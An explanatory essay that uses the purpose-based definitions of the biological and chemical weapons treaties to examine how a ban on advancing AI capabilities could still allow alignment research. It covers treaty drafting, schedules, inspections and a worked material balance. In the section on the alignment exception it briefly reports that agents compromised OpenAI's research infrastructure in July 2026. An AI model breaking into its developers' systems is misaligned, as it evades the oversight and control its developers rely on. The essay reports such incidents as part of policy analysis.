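# The general purpose criterion of the chemical and biological weapons conventions as a template for banning AI research

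## Two weapons treaties and the problem of banning some AI research

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibit or allow any agent according to the purpose for which someone holds it. Lawyers and diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion, though the phrase appears in neither treaty. The rule distinguishes weapons from ordinary laboratory or factory materials. For example, a waterworks may lawfully keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but an army that fills shells with the same gas has made chemical weapons.

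The criterion matters outside arms control because a ban on more capable AI would raise a similar problem by catching some research that the ban's supporters want to keep. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied both conventions, along with nuclear and export-control agreements, for lessons that an international AI agreement could use. They chose agreements about dual-use technologies, which have both permitted and prohibited uses, because AI is also dual-use.

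### What the two treaties prohibit

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. Its members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, including toxins (poisons that living organisms make). They must destroy any such weapons they have or divert them to peaceful purposes, and they may not help anyone else get them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of these weapons, so countries could still lawfully stockpile them. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, counts 189 member states, while *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives 190. The convention has fifteen articles, none of which creates an inspectorate. One gives members a right to exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful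 purposes, so the treaty protects ordinary biology as well as banning its hostile use.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. It prohibits the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons and obliges members to destroy the ones they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the treaty. It has 193 member states and can send inspectors to any of them. In July 2023 it announced the destruction of the last of the 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent that members had declared. The treaty's definition of "chemical weapon" covers more than gas shells. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, it includes every toxic chemical, and every precursor from which someone could make one, unless the holder has it for a purpose the treaty permits and in an amount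 that fits that purpose.

A plain list of banned substances would have included chemicals that a good deal of modern industry uses, though it would have been easier to read and probably easier to enforce. Manufacturers now use phosgene, the most lethal gas of the First World War, to make medicines and pesticides. Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of mustard gas and also a solvent in inks. Doctors treat certain cancers with tiny amounts of nitrogen mustard, a blister agent. Biology has the same difficulty, since researchers who develop a vaccine often need to grow the germ it protects against. A list would also cover only the poisons known when negotiators finished it, so a state that invented a new one could keep as much of it as it liked.

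A ban limited to listed chemicals would have missed chlorine. German forces released around 160 tonnes of it near the Belgian town of Ypres on 22 April 1915, in an attack that EUISS's *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990* describes as the start of modern chemical warfare. World output is now more than 55 million tonnes a year, according to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a 2018 article by an arms-control specialist, so industry makes as much as the Germans released at Ypres about every ninety seconds. No inspectorate could track that volume, and the negotiators of the late 1980s and early 1990s did not believe that anyone would choose chlorine as a weapon again. They left it off the schedules, the treaty's three lists of chemicals, which determine what members declare and what inspectors visit. When investigators later examined whether attackers in Syria had used chlorine,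 its absence from the schedules made no legal difference, because the treaty defines chemical weapons by their purpose and therefore covers chlorine released to kill people.

Under the general purpose criterion, the legality of an agent depends on its holder's intention, which an inspector can't determine by examining the agent alone. Both treaties therefore add a types-and-quantities test, which requires the kind and amount of the agent to fit the purpose its holder claims. An inspector can at least check the kind and amount directly.

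### Two kinds of AI research

Current AI models get most of their behaviour from training. A computer repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its output scores well on whatever the developers are rewarding. The developers don't program the resulting behaviour line by line, so they can make a model much better at a task without knowing how it does the task or what it will do in new situations.

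Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. Examples include changing the training method so that a model solves harder programming problems, and rewriting the software that runs a finished model so that it gives the same answers on half as many chips.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to detect when they do not. One example is interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a team that does this for language models. Another example is building tests that catch a model deceiving its users, and then retraining the model until it stops.

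Both definitions contain the words "meant to". They sort research by its aim, much as the treaties sort chemicals, and neither describes anything a visitor to the laboratory could see. The two kinds of research also share some activities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the steps that have to go right together for capabilities to advance: researchers design improvements, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test ideas at scale, and fold the winning ideas into a main training run. The same list includes catching "unsafe or misaligned behavior during training". Detecting misalignment ordinarily counts as alignment research, and here it is also a step toward a more capable model.

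### How much of the research AI systems do

Automated AI research is AI research in which AI systems propose, run or interpret the experiments. Until recently it was mostly a forecast, but in 2026 it became an ordinary part of both capabilities and alignment work at the leading companies.

OpenAI's researchers use agents, AI systems that work through a task by themselves, writing and running code as they go. According to OpenAI, the agents' total running time in its research organisation was lower than the humans' total working time before June 2026. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Running time doesn't measure how much the agents accomplish, but OpenAI also reports that it has what it calls an automated research intern. This system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled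 researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for a full automated researcher by March 2028.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They monitor training runs well but do badly at some core programming, failing 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Longer tasks need more supervision. In the six months before OpenAI's September account, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Its September figure was 26%, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell,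 2026).

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying for Anthropic how AI assistance affects the pace of progress. It reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly fifteen employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

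The factor of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where one would expect AI to look best. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what the assessment team had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, it seems fairly clear that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires roughly a doubling of pace plausibly attributable to AI. The company has told investors that it may imminently meet that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right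 now*, argues from METR's findings that it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

AI systems do alignment research by much the same method. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended AI safety problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, shared their findings in a common forum and tried again. Anthropic has since had automated researchers work on alignment post-training, the late stage of training in which developers correct a model's behaviour. It calls the results early positive signals that the approach could become practical in the near term. It also cautions that the work may have degraded capabilities that nobody measured, that the tests are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the gains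 survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### The case for an alignment exception, and the case against

Many people who worry about this acceleration worry that it will lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones again. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope this will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear that alignment may not keep up with everything else. OpenAI shares some of that worry, writing that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to aligned, full self-improvement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects that self-improvement will probably kill everyone if it comes as fast as METR's figures suggest, and points out that "we could stop the labs".

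A ban on making AI more capable would have to allow alignment research. If it stopped that research too, developers would know no more about controlling a powerful system when the ban ended than when it began. Anthropic's case for a pause rests on this point. The Decoder reports that the company wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that society and alignment research can catch up. A more immediate reason is that existing models would presumably stay in use during a ban, and someone has to be allowed to study how they misbehave. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service on which it trained its models.

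The argument also extends to alignment research done by AI, though less comfortably. If agents can do in a week what takes a human team months, a ban that allowed only human alignment research might give up most of what the pause was meant to achieve. OpenAI notes that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher.

That sentence is also a reason to distrust the exception, because the reverse is true too. A company that kept its automated researchers for alignment would still have its staff, its chips and a system able to do capabilities research. In the weapons treaties, diversion means moving material from a permitted use to a prohibited one. With automated researchers, it might require only new instructions. For someone whose main fear is recursive self-improvement, the exception preserves what the ban was supposed to stop.

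On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, within the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allotment to other models, which the restriction did not cover, rose by 17.2%. This made up about 85% of the loss, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI concludes that computing power under new controls will flow to other uses. Under an alignment exception, permitted and prohibited work could share a building, and computing power would probably move between them at least as quickly.

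The Biological Weapons Convention lets its members work with dangerous agents for protective purposes. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Wasil and colleagues attribute the treaty's failure to detect the programme to its lack of verification and its reliance on states' own reports. A sceptic can reasonably expect an AI company, or a government that wants an advantage, to pass off banned research as "alignment", just as a state could pass off weapons work as "protective".

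Both sides have a point, and much depends on whether the exception can have a clear boundary that can be defended. A purpose clause in an AI ban would allow or forbid research according to what it is for. Such a clause is not very hard to write, and some AI laws and draft bans already contain similar wording. But suppose two teams at one company run nearly the same training experiment, on the same chips, with the same agents doing most of the work. One team wants a model that deceives its users less often, and the other wants a model that writes better software. Can a law allow the first experiment and forbid the second, and could an inspector who arrived halfway through tell them apart?

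## How the treaties word the purpose test

The diplomats who wrote the two weapons treaties had a problem much like that of the two AI teams, since the same drum of liquid could be found in a pesticide factory or an arsenal. Their answer takes only a few dozen words in each treaty, but the two versions differ in what they require of the holder and in how they treat research.

### The biological convention

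Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which UNODA reproduces, members may "never in any circumstances" develop, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification for prophylactic ...". The same ban covers weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use those agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

The words "never in any circumstances" rule out keeping weapons for retaliation. Several countries had joined the Geneva Protocol on condition that they could reply in kind, so a government could keep germ weapons and still call its policy defensive. The article also covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes those synthesised by a chemist as well as those from a snake or a microbe.

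In an *Introductory Note* to the convention for the United Nations, the international law professor Tuzmukhamedov (2021) takes "prophylactic" and "protective" to cover work such as developing vaccines and antidotes, designing protective gear and building filtration systems. Article X adds the prevention of disease. The convention does not define "peaceful purposes" beyond these examples, so a member with another use in mind has to argue that it belongs with them.

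### The chemical convention

The chemical convention defines chemical weapons so broadly that its ban covers nearly every poisonous substance by default. Under Article II.1(a), toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

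Two further clauses cover munitions and devices specifically designed to do harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use with those munitions. The parts of a weapon count "together or separately", so an empty gas shell is a chemical weapon. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* says that an ordinary artillery piece is not, even if it could fire gas shells.

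Article II.2 defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its action on life processes. It sets no minimum level of toxicity. The definition does not cover harm to plants, so a weedkiller is not a toxic chemical merely because it kills weeds.

Article II.9 then lists the permitted purposes, which the treaty calls "purposes not prohibited", in four groups:

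- Industry, agriculture, research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and other peaceful purposes.
- Protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as training soldiers to use defensive equipment.
- Military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare. Armed forces can use a poisonous fuel, lubricant or cleaner.
- Law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

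The purpose test also applies to tear gas. In *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, Chayes, Meselson and Smith point out that every riot control agent meets the definition of a toxic chemical. It is therefore a chemical weapon unless it is held for a permitted purpose, in a type and amount that fit that purpose. States still disagree about what the exception for policing allows.

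### Two conditions, both necessary

The chemical definition comes down to a short logical condition:

> Lawful = the holder intends a permitted purpose AND the type and quantity fit that purpose.

> Chemical weapon = the holder does not intend a permitted purpose OR the type or quantity does not fit it.

An accuser therefore needs to show only that the holder fails one of the two conditions. The quantity also has to fit the holder's own stated purpose. A university laboratory can't justify having a tonne of some poison by pointing out that factories use tonnes of it.

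Suppose a pesticide factory holds several tonnes of phosgene and has records of a process that consumes that much. The stock is lawful because its purpose is industrial and the amount fits that purpose, even though the same tonnage could also fill shells.

Suppose a defence laboratory holds a single gram to test the filters in gas masks. That is a protective purpose, and a gram fits it. But if a security service keeps the same gram for an assassination, the gram is a chemical weapon. The two cases differ only in intention, and the types-and-quantities test can't distinguish them because a gram is an ordinary amount for a laboratory to have.

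Finally, suppose a warehouse holds forty tonnes of phosgene that its owner describes as industrial stock, but the owner runs no process that uses phosgene and has no customer for it. The stock fails the purpose test even if investigators search the owner's files and find no plan to attack anyone, because the owner has no industrial purpose that would account for forty tonnes.

The intent condition covers small holdings that look normal but are meant for hostile use, and the types-and-quantities test covers large holdings whose purpose nobody can prove. The second test also applies to honest holders, because a government with no hostile plans for an oversized stock might be succeeded by one that has them.

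An agent can fail the test because of its type even when the purpose is permitted. The U.S. government notes, for example, that nobody may use nerve gas to catch escaped prisoners, even though catching them is law enforcement. Whether a quantity is too large is usually a matter of judgement, since neither definition gives a general figure. The chemical treaty comes closest to giving one in its definition of a weapons production facility, which covers plants making chemicals that can be used as weapons and have no permitted use above one tonne a year.

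The biological convention fits this two-part scheme less closely, because its clause on agents mentions types, quantities and justification but not the holder's intent. The natural reading is still that the justification has to be the holder's own, and Tuzmukhamedov describes the test as one of "type/quantity/purpose". A very strict reading might allow a murderer to keep a flask of anthrax bacteria if a vaccine laboratory could justify a flask of the same size, but hardly anyone reads the clause that way. Members have also reaffirmed at three review conferences that any use inconsistent with peaceful purposes violates Article I. Those statements are about use, not possession, but they make it hard to argue that purpose is irrelevant until an attack.

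### Who has to justify what

"No justification" and "intended" set slightly different tests for the holder. Outsiders can examine a justification directly. For example, a laboratory can describe its experiments, and scientists from another country can judge whether the work requires that germ in that quantity. But outsiders have to infer an intention from what the holder has bought, built and written down, because it is a state of mind.

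In principle, both wordings leave it to the holder to explain the purpose. Under the chemical treaty, this is because a chemical is a weapon unless the exception applies, and the holder is the one relying on the exception. However, "intended" has no subject, so the text doesn't specify whose intention counts. The sensible reading seems to be that it is the intention of whoever has the chemical at the time. On that reading, a manufacturer who sells a solvent in good faith has held it lawfully, but the same drum becomes a chemical weapon when it is held by a buyer who intends to make mustard gas with it.

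In a dispute, much of the burden of proof shifts to the accuser. Members of the biological convention must have a justification for what they hold, but they don't have to file it. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations and, if those fail, complain to the Security Council. Tuzmukhamedov notes that it has to support the complaint with all possible evidence.

Zanders (2015), in *A Century of Chemical Weapons*, argues for using the same default in nuclear disarmament. A treaty would prohibit all uranium enrichment except for listed purposes, and diplomats would no longer have to haggle over how many centrifuges a country may run. This seems optimistic, because someone would still have to decide how many centrifuges a civilian fuel programme needs, which is the types-and-quantities test again. The default would still have some value, because it would change who has to make the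 case for a given number.

### How negotiators came to choose purpose

The first legal definition of a chemical weapon appeared in the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, which banned Germany from having such weapons. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, regards this three-part definition as the forerunner of those in both conventions. But the treaty was imposed on a defeated country. When the victors considered restricting themselves, their own chemical industries were an obstacle.

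At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee on gas decided it could not restrict the manufacture of any particular gas, because several had growing peacetime uses. Some members thought laws might limit quantities, but the majority considered even this impracticable. According to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the subcommittee was willing to protect cities from gas but let armies use it on each other. The American delegation overruled its own experts and got a ban on the use of gas into the treaty, which never entered into force because France objected to its submarine provisions.

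The United States tried again in May 1925, at a conference on the arms trade in Geneva. Its delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed to prohibit the export of gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". The proposal used the word "intended" almost seventy years before the chemical convention. But the delegates looked for a difference in the chemicals themselves. France asked for a definition of the characteristics that separated war gases from other gases, and a military committee consulted scientists.

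The scientists could find no such difference. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) recounts that a French professor, Mayer, reported that most of the substances were common materials, which industry made in large quantities in peacetime, and that making them differed very little from making medicines. An American professor, Zanetti, added that a chemical plant could switch to war production almost overnight. The committee gave up on an export ban. Countries without a chemical industry were relieved, since the ban would have cut off their supply while their industrial neighbours went on making gas.

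A deeper problem with Burton's wording was that no general rule of international law then prohibited gas warfare, so "intended for war" did not describe an unlawful purpose. The delegates concluded that they had to ban the use of gas before they could sensibly restrict anything else, and the Geneva Protocol banned it. Zanders treats a ban on use as a precondition for the general purpose criterion. For other technologies too, a purpose clause can work only after countries have agreed on what nobody may do.

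The League of Nations' disarmament conference took up the question again. In May 1932 a special commission rejected definitions based on toxicity and on chemical composition because it wanted to cover every toxic chemical, including tear gas and undiscovered ones. It therefore made prohibition the default and exempted a limited number of purposes, which included defence against gas but not stockpiling gas for deterrence.

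A British draft of March 1933 put this into treaty language but divided chemicals into two classes. For substances "exclusively suited" to chemical or incendiary warfare, it banned manufacture, trade and possession, except in the quantities needed for protective experiments, therapeutic research and laboratory work. Governments would have had to report the quantities for their protective experiments to an international commission. For substances with both peaceful and military uses, the draft banned possession only "with intent to use them" in violation of the treaty. The chemical convention later applied both the quantity test and the intent test to every toxic chemical, which removed the need to decide which ones were suited only to war.

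The disarmament conference failed, and governments did little more with the idea until the 1960s. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical weapons and before them, which UNODA describes as the start of the split between the two. Britain followed with a draft convention on 10 July 1969. Fred Mulley, the minister responsible, told Parliament that it would ban the production and possession of biological agents as well as their use, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, *Chemical and Biological Warfare*).

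Guthrie's *A Chronology of Events Relating to Chemical & Biological Warfare* (2007) reproduces the British draft, which covered biological agents whose types and quantities had "no independent peaceful justification", whether for preventing disease or for anything else. This wording contains most of the final formula. "Independent" presumably excluded a justification that made sense only for a country with a weapons programme. In July 1970, Britain agreed to an American amendment that added toxins (NZPA-Reuter, *Germ Warfare Britain Accepts U.S. Amendment*).

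The Soviet Union and its allies had wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 they submitted their own draft covering only biological weapons. On 5 August the American and Soviet camps presented identical texts. The US State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972* reprints the American one, which referred to agents with no justification for "prophylactic or other peaceful purposes". The revised version that twelve delegations submitted on 28 September added "protective" and "never in any circumstances".

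A treaty banning chemical weapons took another two decades, and negotiators kept returning to the idea of a list of banned chemicals. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971) mentions an Italian working paper on the problems of compiling one. A later paper in the United Nations disarmament records compared a list of names with other approaches. It concluded that the general purpose criterion needed to be combined with toxicity criteria based on lethality and other properties.

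The request for a threshold was reasonable, since a definition without one covers many harmless products. But the negotiators kept thresholds out of the definition and used lists only for the schedules. This allowed a broad prohibition without requiring every user of a mildly poisonous chemical to report it.

### Research and development

The biological convention prohibits members from developing biological weapons, but its prohibitions do not mention research. The British draft of 1969 would have obliged members "not to conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of the prohibited agents.

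The lack of a ban on research may be partly an accident of drafting, and does not necessarily mean that the negotiators rejected one. Joseph Godber, a British minister, told Parliament in November 1971 that the final text covered much the same ground as the British draft but stemmed directly from the Soviet one (Hansard 1971).

There were good reasons not to restrict research. Weapons programmes and medical schools both need to know how microbes cause disease, how to identify them quickly and how to vaccinate against them. The Washington subcommittee had decided in 1922 that research into new war gases "cannot be prohibited, restricted or supervised". Robert Borden, Canada's delegate at the same conference, added that even countries that did not intend to use gas could not stop studying how to resist it.

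The convention does not define "develop", so states and scholars have had to decide for themselves where research ends and development begins. A common reading treats the study of an agent as research, and work on turning it into a usable weapon, such as engineering a device to spread it, as development. It is much less clear how to classify an experiment that makes a germ more dangerous in order to learn what a vaccine would have to withstand.

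When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, the United States kept research and development for defensive purposes. It allowed research into the offensive aspects of agents only as far as this was needed to work out defences. Tuzmukhamedov likewise reads the convention as allowing defensive research and development, whether or not it is called peaceful.

The convention still limits research, however. A scientist who works with a dangerous microbe has to acquire and retain it, and Article I covers both. The experiment itself may escape the prohibition, but the stored microbes still need a justification. The convention places almost no limits on research that requires no agent, such as theory and design on paper, until it becomes development.

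The chemical convention instead lists research among its permitted purposes, in a series that ends with "or other peaceful purposes". The word "other" implies that the research has to be peaceful too, so a chemist who looks for a better poison gas for an army can't make the work lawful by calling it research. The treaty separately allows research into means of protection. In practice, whether work is allowed depends on its aim under the chemical convention and on the stage it has reached under the biological convention.

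A ban on making AI more capable would have to apply to research itself, so it would resemble the discarded British clause on "research aimed at production" more than the biological convention that countries signed. The chemical convention is a closer model for the wording, but its criterion still applies to a chemical that somebody holds, and research matters as the reason for holding it.

### Agents that nobody had listed

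The best-known test of whether the criterion covers unlisted agents involved the Novichoks, nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret late in the Cold War. The treaty's schedules did not list them when it entered into force in 1997. In March 2018 attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died in July after coming into contact with the same agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

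The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the agent. It counted as a chemical weapon without any amendment to the treaty, because it could kill people through its chemical action, which made it a toxic chemical under Article II.2, and attempted murder is not one of the purposes listed in Article II.9. The U.S. government had described the definition as covering "all known and unknown, and future toxic chemicals" that a holder could not justify for permitted purposes.

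In November 2019 the members agreed to add Novichok agents to the schedules, the first time they had changed the lists. The additions took effect in June 2020. Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found that the nerve agent in his samples was structurally similar to the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list. A ban on listed chemicals alone would not have covered this agent, but the general purpose criterion already prohibited using it to poison someone.

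The criterion was less useful for finding these agents before an attack, because routine inspections follow the schedules. The U.S. government analysis emphasized the breadth of the definition but predicted that most members would "likely focus on the Schedules" when deciding what counted as a chemical weapon.

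## How purpose is checked in chemistry

Inspectors under the chemical convention can't see what an owner plans to do with a chemical, so they look for signs that often accompany a hostile purpose. A plant might make a chemical that has hardly any civilian use, make far more of one than its customers buy, or keep records that don't match what is in its tanks. Most of this checking follows the convention's schedules, which rank chemicals by how useful they are as weapons and how much of them industry needs.

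### The schedules and their thresholds

Schedule 1 covers agents that states have developed as weapons, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas, along with some of their closest precursors. These have little or no peaceful use, so the treaty can restrict them tightly without hindering industry. According to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, a member state may make at most one tonne of them a year, and the amount it may hold at any time is also capped. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* adds that a state may send them only to another member, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and that the recipient may not pass them on to a third country.

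Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year of Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, for research or medicine doesn't have to declare it. Larger amounts have to come from an approved facility, and the treaty limits each reaction vessel in a country's main facility to 100 litres. A government that wanted an arsenal would need larger equipment, which it couldn't easily pass off as a laboratory's.

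Pearson's *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion* (2006) puts the amount needed for a single chemical attack at about one tonne, and for a militarily significant capability at 300 tonnes or more. On those figures, the one-tonne ceiling rules out an arsenal, but a state that misused its whole allowance could probably carry out one attack.

Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial use, usually in modest amounts. It has three declaration thresholds: one kilogram a year for BZ, an incapacitating drug; 100 kilograms for the other toxic chemicals, such as amiton; and one tonne for precursors, such as thiodiglycol. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for companies that file declarations, says these are one-tenth of the levels at which the OPCW may inspect a site.

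Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses on a large scale, including phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. A plant has to declare them only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year. According to *Thresholds*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, inspections start at 200 tonnes.

A fourth class covers plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals that are on no schedule. The UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016) explains that these plants are included because their equipment is versatile. A pesticide factory, for example, might be able to switch to making chemical weapons. The production threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because many of the classic war gases contain one of these elements.

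| Class | Examples | Plants declare above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 grams, for research and medicine | Any declared facility | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | BZ; amiton; thiodiglycol | 1 kg; 100 kg; 1 tonne | 10 kg; 1 tonne; 10 tonnes | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
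| Other chemical production facilities | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 130 |

The thresholds apply a rough types-and-quantities test in advance. The less plausible a chemical's peaceful use is, the less of it a plant can make before it has to report it. But a factory can still make 29 tonnes of phosgene a year without declaring it, which by Pearson's figure might be enough for more than two dozen attacks. The general purpose criterion covers that phosgene, but inspectors will not check what it is for.

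### Declarations, visits and samples

Each member state sets up a national authority to carry out the convention. Companies report to this authority, which reports to the OPCW. The treaty's verification annex, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, gives states 90 days after the end of each year to declare what their plants did. States have to declare a Schedule 2 plant if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three years or is expected to in the next one, so a company can't take a plant out of the system by pausing production for a year.

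States also declare their imports and exports of listed chemicals, so the OPCW can compare the two ends of a sale. If one country reports selling 50 tonnes and the other reports receiving 30, somebody has to explain the difference. The OPCW's revised *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) includes guidance on resolving such discrepancies, many of which are probably clerical. Pearson (2002) reported in *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference* that national authorities at a NATO workshop that year wanted a common set of chemical names for declarations and better ways to resolve inconsistencies in trade figures.

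The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but warned that rising travel costs, worsening security and restrictions in several countries might keep it from completing the 2026 plan. Several thousand plants are open to inspection, so most will probably go years between inspections.

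Inspectors check different things at different classes of plant. At a Schedule 2 site, they check that no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals are present, that production and consumption match the declaration, and that nobody has diverted the Schedule 2 chemicals to weapons. At Schedule 3 sites and plants in the fourth class, their only specific aim is to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. Only about a quarter of the 2025 inspections were therefore specifically meant to check that a dual-use chemical had not been diverted. Inspectors have 24 hours at a plant in the fourth class, and experts at the 2002 workshop doubted that this was long enough.

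Inspectors can take samples from a tank, a pipe or a waste stream. They usually analyse these on site with instruments that separate a mixture and identify each compound by the fragments it breaks into. Companies worry about trade secrets, so the software can run in a restricted mode that reports only matches with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty. A new poison could therefore go through the machine without producing a match. If the result is in doubt, the OPCW can send sealed portions of the sample to outside laboratories it has approved.

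A sample can sometimes reveal what was at a site years earlier. In August 2025 OPCW inspectors sampled decaying barrels buried in Syria and found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Further samples in January 2026 contained a second agent. Finding a Schedule 1 agent in a barrel is nearly enough to establish its purpose. But phosgene is also used to make pesticides, so a sample confirming its presence in a pesticide plant doesn't show whether it is intended for weapons.

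### A worked material balance

For chemicals like phosgene or thiodiglycol, inspectors have to ask where the material went. A material balance does this in roughly the way an accountant checks a cash box. Everything a plant had or made must still be in a tank, or have gone to a customer, into another product or into the waste. Here is one year at an imaginary plant that makes a Schedule 2 precursor, with invented numbers:

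| Item | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 12 |
| Made during the year | +240 |
| Sold to customers | −205 |
| Turned into other products on site | −30 |
| Recorded waste and spills | −3 |
| Stock that should remain on 31 December | 14 |
| Stock that inspectors measure | 10 |
| **Unexplained gap** | **4** |

Four missing tonnes sounds alarming, but every figure in the table has some error. Suppose the typical error is 1% on production (2.4 tonnes), 0.5% on sales (about 1 tonne), 1 tonne on waste and 0.4 tonnes on everything else. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the final figure is the square root of the sum of their squares:

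> √(2.4² + 1.0² + 1.0² + 0.4²) ≈ 2.8 tonnes

The gap is about 1.4 times the typical error. If the errors follow a bell curve, an honest plant would appear at least four tonnes short about one year in thirteen. If all 49 Schedule 2 inspections in 2025 had been at honest plants like this one, inspectors would have found a gap this large at three or four of them.

A gap of 12 tonnes would be more than four times the typical error, so ordinary measurement error would be very unlikely to explain it. Something in the records would be wrong, but the gap alone wouldn't show what. An employee might have stolen the chemical, the owner might have sold some without an invoice to avoid tax, or a meter might have read too high all year. Someone might also have diverted the chemical to make mustard gas. Inspectors would have to look at other evidence, such as delivery logs and meter calibrations, and the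 owner would have to explain the gap.

A balance with no gap doesn't prove that the plant followed the rules either. The simplest way to cheat is to leave a whole batch out of the books. Inspectors can look for a missing batch by checking raw materials. If each tonne of product takes 0.8 tonnes of an ingredient and the plant bought 208 tonnes of that ingredient, it could have made 260 tonnes of product, 20 more than it recorded. But a determined cheat would buy the ingredient off the books too. The balance also covers only the plant, so it can't show what customers did with the 205 tonnes they bought.

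An error of 2.8 tonnes is more than Pearson's figure of one tonne for an attack, although a tonne of precursor is not a tonne of finished agent. At a plant ten times as large with the same percentage errors, the uncertainty would be well over 20 tonnes. Material balances are therefore better at catching large diversions than small ones. They work only because a chemical, unlike a computer file, can't be copied.

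### Syria's false declaration

All these checks start from what a state declares, and states can lie, as Syria did. It joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. Syria declared a stockpile and 27 production facilities. By the OPCW's account, other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 facilities.

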